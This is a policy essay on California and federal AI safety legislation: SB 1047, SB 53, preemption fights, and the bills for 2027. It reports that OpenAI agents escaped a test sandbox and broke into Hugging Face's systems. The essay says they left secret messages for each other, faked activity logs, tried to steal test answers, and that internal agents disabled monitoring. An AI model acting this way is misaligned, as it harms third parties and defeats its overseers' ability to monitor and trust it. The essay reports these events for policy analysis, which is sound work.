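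Sunny Gandhi of Encode replied to the delegation in *Setting the Record Straight* that Congress could override California at any time by passing its own law, and that preemption "exists precisely for this purpose". This answers the charge that a state would be usurping a federal role, but it assumes that Congress would replace the state law with something. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have provided no replacement.

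States can also try different rules, as California and New York have done with reporting deadlines and Illinois with an audit law, and let Congress copy what works. But experiments take time to produce results, and state legislatures are still slow, though faster than Congress. SB 53 took effect almost two years after SB 1047 was introduced. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California bills usually take effect the following January, and that an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, can bring that date forward.

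Wiener's forecast about Congress has held up. On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration "are both moving on AI governance", according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024). In a letter, ARI urged the members who had asked for the veto to take the lead on the parts of SB 1047 they had said they liked, especially whistleblower protection. Two years later, Mission Local reported that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Trump had also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, a large part of the federal framework OpenAI had praised, within six months of the company's letter.

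Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, even after OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems that summer. Khanna said "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level". He wants an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training he blames for the incident. Most of the other signers declined to comment or did not respond.

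Khanna may be right that a federal regulator would be better, but none was available as an alternative to SB 1047. To justify the veto on these grounds, he would have to show that a California law would have made a good federal law less likely. Lofgren's doubts about the science and about open models don't depend on the bill's effect on federal legislation, so she could reasonably maintain her opposition to the bill even if Congress never acts.

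### How a state law can change federal policy

A state law gives Congress a text to copy. At a conference in Washington in February 2026, Wiener said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He called it "absurd" for federal leaders to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either. He admitted it was too early to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month.

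Congress could make SB 53 a national standard either as a floor, which would let states demand more of developers, or as a ceiling, which would forbid it. A ceiling would prevent California from bringing back mandatory audits, which Wiener predicted might happen under the state's next governor. Companies have much more reason to want a ceiling, so advocates who propose SB 53 to Congress need to say which version they mean.

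State laws can also make companies want a federal one. OpenAI (2025) complained of 1,000 state AI bills and compared them to state-by-state rules on transistors during the Space Race. The more state laws differ, the more a company would concede to have one national law instead. Suppose complying with California's law costs a developer $5 million a year. If nine more states copy it and each adds $200,000 in paperwork, a single national law saves the developer $1.8 million a year. If the nine states write their own rules, which cost $3 million each, the national law saves $27 million.

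These figures are invented, but they illustrate a trade-off for sponsors of state laws. Matching laws are easier to defend against the charge of creating a patchwork, and Phillips-Robins and Singer wrote that convergence could prepare the way for national standards. But companies that face matching state laws have less reason to accept a demanding federal law in their place. After Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, advocates could answer the patchwork complaint more easily but probably had less leverage in negotiating a federal law.

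The danger for advocates is that companies will ask Congress to remove the state laws without accepting anything in return. The Trump administration tried to start removing those laws without Congress.

### What the December 2025 order can and cannot do

Trump signed the order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. It calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and directs federal officials to act against burdensome state laws until Congress adopts one.

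The executive order cannot cancel a state law. The US Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and rules that agencies make with powers Congress gave them override conflicting state laws, but an executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. Developers in California still had to obey SB 53 from 1 January 2026.

Officials can still sue, and the order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. One argument the order suggests is that states are unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce. That case is hard to win when a law treats local and out-of-state companies alike. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined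 pigs, which applied wherever farmers raised them.

The order also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make states with listed laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". That qualification matters because Congress decides what conditions federal grants can carry. A state can also keep its law and give up the money, though that is easier for California than for a poor rural state.

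Two other parts of the order are directly relevant to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The Commerce Department's list had to include laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, though it may have no authority over AI developers' safety reports because it regulates communications. Requiring transparency instead of imposing liability had made SB 53 easier to pass, but it also put the law in a category that the order singled out.

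The order asked White House advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. It did not ask them to spare frontier safety laws. Cruz had offered Blackburn a similar exemption for child safety in 2025. Both exemptions reassured some of the safety advocates' allies but left the advocates' own laws open to preemption.

The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Neither the funding conditions nor the communications commission's inquiry could properly begin without the list.

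### The Colorado case

The federal government apparently first tried to invalidate a state AI law under the new policy in April 2026, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*. It joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed on 9 April against Colorado's law, the only state AI law the order mentioned. The law required companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning AI decisions that treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex.

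The Justice Department argued that Colorado was violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies correct for unintended differences between groups while allowing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument doesn't apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate how models treat different groups.

Colorado's response to the lawsuit is more worrying for other states, because it shows that a state may retreat before any judge has decided whether its law is valid. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a compromise bill that would remove the required bias audits and disclosures and delay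 the law until January 2027. The lawsuit wasn't the only reason for the retreat, since some Coloradans were already trying to amend the law before xAI sued.

No court seems to have ruled yet on SB 53 or the RAISE Act. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), California sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026 for allegedly misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Older laws on deception and public safety can support such accusations, so the court might decide the case without ruling on SB 53.

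### Federal action without a statute

Another executive order, in June 2026, called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that officials had created one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

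This partly supports OpenAI's 2024 argument, since no state has export controls or could have acted so forcefully. But officials acted at their own discretion, and a future president can drop the framework as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. The voluntary framework also does not displace state law, so a company that shows federal officials its model in advance may still have to publish a safety plan in California.

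### The preemption bills of 2026

Only Congress could give companies the uniform rule they wanted. The White House published its National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, and two serious attempts at legislation followed.

| Proposal | What it would do to state laws | What it would require of developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 moratorium | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | Nothing | Struck out by the Senate in July 2025 |
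| Draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, June 2026 | Stop states regulating the development of AI models for three years | Address and disclose catastrophic risks, with audits twice a year | Leading House Democrats rejected it within hours |
| Senate talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, September 2026 | Override state AI laws | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks; the government could block unsafe models | At a standstill by 29 September |

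Obernolte is a California Republican and Trahan a Massachusetts Democrat. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models", a description that fits both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. SB 1047 would have required audits once a year. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft still did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

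Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators were considering a bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court. SB 1047 also included a duty of care, but it let developers make the first decision about whether to withhold a dangerous model. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

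Everett and Gold (2026) reported two weeks later in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that no committee would act before the November election. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, the weeks after the election before new members take their seats, and that he was "frustrated by that".

Another bipartisan bill, introduced in July, revived the idea of a kill switch. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* says the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm. The bill's sponsors cited the OpenAI incident.

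### Whether state laws brought on preemption

The demand for preemption is older than California's and New York's safety laws. OpenAI asked for federal rules in place of state ones in August 2024, and House Republicans proposed the moratorium before either legislature had passed its law. In the December order, the administration objected to 50 different sets of rules and named Colorado's discrimination law. It would probably have issued much the same order without SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because it could still have objected to hundreds of other state bills. SB 1047 may have contributed more to the demand for preemption than either law, as the best-known example of what a state might try.

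State action may instead have led supporters of preemption to offer more in exchange for it. In spring 2025 they offered no safety rules in return for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. By June 2026 they were offering audits in return for a three-year ban, and by September they had added a duty of care. This fits the bargaining argument for state laws. A company has little reason to accept federal rules if it faces no state ones, but it may accept a federal law to be rid of several state laws.

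But other things changed over the same months. The moratorium's failure had shown that preemption alone could not pass, and most bills need Democratic votes in the Senate whatever the states do. The summer's AI incidents helped bring about the July shutdown bill and probably made the Senate draft stricter. They can't explain the audits in the June draft, which came out before OpenAI disclosed its incident. State laws plausibly contributed to those audits, though nobody involved has said so publicly, and the audits would protect people only if they became law.

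By not waiting for Congress, safety advocates have so far gained two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and no federal law has preempted them. But both laws are cheap for large companies to follow, which may be one reason the Justice Department chose to fight Colorado first. Moses wants California to set binding standards that a model must meet before release, and expects the department's task force to resist. Companies would have a much stronger reason to seek preemption of a law like that, and advocates would have more reason to demand something in return.

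## Whether the weaker law was worth accepting

In July 2026, about half a year after SB 53 took effect, hundreds of AI agents (programs that pursue a goal with little supervision) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said it found out only when Hugging Face got in touch, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed that November.

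OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their AI systems had got into other organisations' systems without permission, and SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

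Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Safety advocates had given up liability and audits for a law that was supposed to produce evidence about dangerous AI. That law did not cover the first big incident.

### Hindsight about the veto

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack because "multiple state pathways" could have triggered the law. Alex Bores called the veto a mistake and compared it to waiting for an attack before planning a defence. Nathan Calvin said that under SB 1047, California could have begun setting up mandatory audits, and companies would have had to take extra measures against losing control of their models. An unnamed former OpenAI employee estimated that the bill "would have sped up state AI policy by about two years".

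Wiener, Bores and Calvin had all worked to pass such laws, and Wiener was running for Congress, so none of them is neutral. The former employee's estimate of a two-year delay is easier to check. It is right for audits, since SB 1047's would have started in January 2026 and the ones Illinois now requires start in 2028. The delay for published safety plans was about one year, since a bill signed in September 2024 would normally have taken effect in January 2025. Both figures assume that SB 1047 would have survived lawsuits, federal pressure and later amendment.

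Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied that the question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It does not require recommendations on the definition of a critical safety incident, which was the one that mattered in July, though legislators can amend that definition as they can any law.

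### Whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack

Wiener's claim depends on the final text of SB 1047 that the California Legislature sent to Newsom.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must report | Any of four kinds of event that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm, including a model acting on its own when no user asked it to, and a critical failure of controls | Theft of a model's weights or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; or a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
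| Size of the harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage |
| Incidents during tests | No exemption | The deception category leaves out tests designed to bring out that behaviour |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
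| Who receives the report | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services |
| Models used only inside the company | Safety plan and reasonable care from before training; the ban on using an unreasonably dangerous model exempts training and "reasonable evaluation" | The published safety plan must cover internal use; the state receives confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
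| Outside audits | Every year from 1 January 2026 | None |

Most of SB 53's categories clearly don't fit the attack, because nobody died or was hurt and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. The deception category is a closer call. Mission Local reported that investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The agents were trying to steal the answers to a test of their hacking skills. The exemption for tests arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive OpenAI.

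The remaining condition is a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow's reading of it is reasonable, but a court could well decide that hundreds of agents hiding their tracks while they attacked another company did show an increased risk.

The attack on Hugging Face fits two of SB 1047's categories much more easily, because nobody had asked the agents to carry it out and the controls that should have kept them inside the test had failed. But an event in either category counts only if it demonstrably makes critical harm more likely. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that a break-in at one company did not make a $500 million disaster more likely, much as state officials apparently concluded under SB 53.

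However, the reports would have gone to a different official, Attorney General Rob Bonta. He has since argued in court that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection, so he is unlikely to have agreed that the July attack was too minor to report. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report it, though the text leaves more room for argument than he suggested.

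Reporting the July attack would have gained the state little time, because OpenAI went public within the month. The attorney general would have known at most a couple of weeks before everyone else. A report on the events of May could have mattered more. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity that month, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in the same month. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If OpenAI knew enough in May, the state would have had about two months' warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

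### Whether SB 1047 would have prevented it

SB 1047 was much weaker on prevention, because its strictest rules exempted training and reasonable evaluation, and OpenAI was evaluating its models when the agents got out. Before using a model for anything else, a developer had to assess its dangers, put safeguards in place and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable.

Bonta could have argued that the evaluation wasn't reasonable. His complaint says OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and deliberately left out or removed protections that its public products have. A judge might have accepted that argument, but only after the attack.

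The safety plan and the duty of reasonable care took effect before training began, but they were aimed at preventing catastrophes. A company could take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or $500 million in damage and still run a test environment with a security hole. The shutdown capability wouldn't have helped while OpenAI didn't know an attack was under way.

The audits had a better chance. An auditor would have had to assess the company's internal controls in detail, and might have noticed that nobody was watching the tests closely enough. But the audits would have begun only that year, so OpenAI's first might not have been finished by July. The auditor would also have needed to look at test environments, but in 2024 most people were more worried about what models might do after release.

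Larger penalties might have made companies more careful. If the computing power used to train a model cost $500 million, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation that led to property damage or theft could have reached $50 million, plus damages, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The $500 million figure is hypothetical, but current frontier models cost enough to train that the gap would be large.

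SB 1047 would probably have made the attack somewhat less likely. Calvin suggested that it could have helped "prevent these sort of loss-of-control incidents." The audits could plausibly have done that if they had started early enough, but this is much less plausible for the rest of the bill.

### Finding out what happened

SB 1047 would have made the biggest difference after the attack. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate, but restricted them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Calvin thought they had done a good job within those limits, but said the report contained little about "OpenAI's organizational failures".

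SB 1047 would have prevented such limits on an auditor by requiring the company to provide whatever unredacted material the auditor needed to check compliance. The company would also have had to show the attorney general the full audit on request.

Without those powers, Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November. Bonta complained that the company had answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, while withholding details of other incidents (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

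The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The court has not yet decided the case.

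The lawsuit shows that California could act against a developer without SB 1047. It also reflects badly on SB 53, because the state's attorney general said he could not find out the "true extent" of the problem even with that transparency law in force.

The law's confidentiality rules make its results hard for outsiders to judge. Incident reports and summaries about internal models are both confidential, and the first anonymised overview isn't due until January 2027. In October, according to Bonta, OpenAI revealed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to SB 53's deception category than the July attack does, since it apparently happened outside a test. OpenAI may have reported it to the state, but the public can't check.

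### What advocates could have had in 2025

Wiener and the others were judging Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047. A year later, the advocates had to decide for themselves whether to support a weakened SB 53 or hold out for a stronger bill and risk another veto or no law at all.

Holding out for a stronger bill would probably not have stopped or exposed the July attack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added an audit requirement to SB 53, which advocates gave up in the final cuts. But the audits would not have started until 2030, so no auditor would have visited OpenAI by the summer of 2026 even if the requirement had survived. Advocates could have done better only if Newsom had signed something close to SB 1047 in 2025, and there is no sign that he would have.

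A better objection is that a weak law can make legislators feel they have dealt with the problem. The Transparency Coalition had raised this fear about SB 1047 itself, and the governor's office came close to confirming it in September 2026, when it answered questions about the attack by pointing to SB 53. But Newsom ordered his agencies to work on stricter rules just nine days after Mission Local published that reply. If SB 53 had made him complacent, his complacency ended soon after the incidents became public.

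### Stronger laws before the summer

Many supporters of SB 53 hoped it would lead to stronger laws. The best evidence for this is the laws from before OpenAI's announcement, because nobody can attribute them to the attack.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists several state measures on independent verification of AI. In April 2026 Virginia told a state commission to study whether independent bodies should check AI systems. In May Connecticut passed a pilot programme that lets the state choose up to five such bodies. Illinois went much further. SB 315, which became law in July, requires large frontier developers to have yearly outside audits of their catastrophic risk assessments from 2028. Because the legislature had to pass SB 315 before the governor could sign it, most of the work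 on the bill was probably complete before the public heard about Hugging Face.

The Illinois law supports the case for accepting SB 53. It restored the audits that California and New York had both dropped, and set an earlier starting date than any version of SB 53 had. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in both Illinois and New York. Companies could no longer treat California's law as the most that any state would require.

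Ziosi's report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" that should not be the last, and says the state must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. That conclusion may be right, but some of the report's contributors were partly assessing their own advice. Tino Cuéllar helped lead the governor's working group, and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, had favoured transparency over liability since 2024.

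SB 53 also doesn't fully explain the interest in audits, since it doesn't require any. SB 1047 and the working group's recommendations did, and they may have influenced the 2026 proposals as much as SB 53 did. Legislators would also have become more interested in outside checks as AI models grew more capable, whatever California had done.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had tried to soften the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

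OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models that were still being trained or evaluated, and to make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal controls. These changes addressed what had gone wrong in July, and would have filled a gap that also existed in SB 1047's strictest rules.

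The company's definition of a serious incident, however, covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably have counted, but agents that faked their logs and disabled monitoring without touching anyone else's systems would not have, even though such behaviour may be the best early warning of a worse incident.

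OpenAI also had reasons to want a new rule that had little to do with changing its mind. It had already made the attack public, and a law covering every developer would require its competitors to disclose similar problems. Its answer to the lawsuit likewise called for practical standards "for the entire industry". The request was still useful to safety advocates, because OpenAI had argued in 2024 that states should leave these risks to the federal government and was now asking a state to regulate them.

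### Newsom returns to the vetoed ideas

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state approve independent verification organisations, which are bodies with the expertise to review AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, makes AI auditors register with the state from 2029 and meet standards of independence. Neither bill requires developers to hire an auditor, but SB 813 gives them some reason to. Under that bill, Moses notes, a company can use a completed audit as evidence if someone later sues it over harm, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

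Voluntary audits leave the companies in control, which was the problem with the investigation of the July attack. Kalkar and colleagues warn that developers largely decide what evaluators may examine, how long they have and what they can publish. Kalkar's group wants lawmakers to settle these matters before the auditing industry gets used to working on the companies' terms. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let evaluators work in their offices with access much like an employee's, but disputes over publishing have already begun.

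On 18 September Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It directed agencies to speed up the two auditing laws and to recommend, within about two months, state policy on mandatory independent checks, evaluators based inside companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observed that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

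The agencies' report came out on 18 November. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), it recommends baseline safety standards for all AI developers and independent testing at every stage from training to release. It also recommends letting the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsom invited Congress to adopt the plan, or at least to treat it as a minimum.

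These recommendations go well beyond SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their own models but let them decide when to do so, while the new plan would let the state order a shutdown. Two years after opponents attacked SB 1047 over its "kill switch", CalMatters used the phrase in the title of *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

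Newsom had been consistent in one respect, since he complained in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and the new baseline standards would apply to every developer. But he leaves office in January, so it will be up to others to act on his report. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation.

### The bills for 2027

California legislators introduced their bills on 7 December 2026. Two of them matter most here.

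AB 1, by Bauer-Kahan with Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas as co-author, would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises AB 1 in *RTFB* as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". The bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk and lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's.

SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, is meant to slow AI development. It would cap the share of a company's computing power that can go to AI research, set a minimum for spending on safety, and make companies wait before using a new model to develop the next one. The state could also limit how quickly models improve. According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, developers would also have to report monthly how they divide their computing power between safety research and advancing their models, and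 independent evaluators would check the figures.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Law since July 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state approve bodies that review AI systems; no developer has to use one | Newsom signed it in September 2026; the approval criteria are due by 1 May 2027 |
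| California AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register from 2029; no developer has to hire one | Newsom signed it in September 2026 |
| Report under Executive Order N-9-26 | Recommends mandatory testing and a state shutdown power | Published on 18 November 2026; not binding |
| California AB 1 | Would add evaluators inside companies and stronger enforcement to SB 53 | Introduced on 7 December 2026; no vote yet |
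| California SB 27 | Would limit the computing power used for AI research | Introduced on 7 December 2026; no vote yet |

Attorney General Bonta is sponsoring both bills, and Encode is a co-sponsor. Some employees of companies the bills would regulate have expressed support, though this does not commit their employers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI backs both bills, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called them urgent and hoped that Google would support them.

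Bonta also supports other bills, including one on developer liability. Advocates who gave up liability in 2025 could still ask for it later, though nobody yet knows whether the legislature will pass the bill.

### Whether the first law or the incidents made the difference

In his September order, Newsom presents SB 53 as the foundation for further work. He also says his recent actions came as AI agents were defeating companies' security and people were apparently trying to make biological weapons with AI. A governor would naturally want to present a change of course as continuity, so his account of SB 53's role deserves some suspicion.

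The timing suggests that the incidents did more than SB 53 to change what politicians were willing to consider. Before 21 July, states were passing pilot programmes, studies and, in Illinois, an audit requirement with a long delay. Afterwards, California's governor proposed a power to shut models down and a senator proposed limits on computing. Mowshowitz wrote that SB 27 would have been far outside political possibility a year earlier, and that even he would not have endorsed such a bill then because he feared the state would carry it out badly. SB 53 had already been law for more than two months at that earlier date.

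Thomas Woodside had defended SB 53's transparency requirements as a way to find out what the harms would be, so that later laws could deal with them. Legislators did respond to evidence much as he expected, but the evidence that changed people's minds did not come through SB 53. Hugging Face noticed the attack, OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and researchers and journalists supplied most of the rest.

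Still, SB 53 gave people something definite to fix. When Snow testified that the attack fell below the threshold, legislators could see which definition had failed, and OpenAI could propose an amendment to it. AB 1 would probably have taken longer to write without existing terms, reporting channels and responsible officials. The Office of Emergency Services has also gained some expertise, since Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there. These advantages are modest, because after the summer of 2026 California would very likely have considered a strong AI bill even without an earlier law to amend, and legislators could have copied the text of SB 1047.

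Advocates were right to accept SB 53 in 2025, mainly because refusing it would have gained them little. This does not imply that the weak law produced the strong ones.

### The cost of the delay

The time lost since 2024 matters more if AI is improving quickly. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. If he is right, a two-year delay in audits could mean the first auditors arrive after they were most needed. If progress is slower, California can still make up much of the delay, and auditors will have had time to learn how to do the job.

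The new bills face the same problem. The legislature begins substantive work on 4 January 2027, and a law passed that year would ordinarily take effect in January 2028. Moses wants to use an urgency clause to make a shutdown law take effect sooner. That requires a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. SB 53 met that threshold with 57 and 29, but SB 1047 got only 48 in the Assembly. AB 1 asks much more of companies than SB 53 did, so its sponsors may have to choose between a stronger law that takes effect in 2028 and a weaker one that takes effect immediately.
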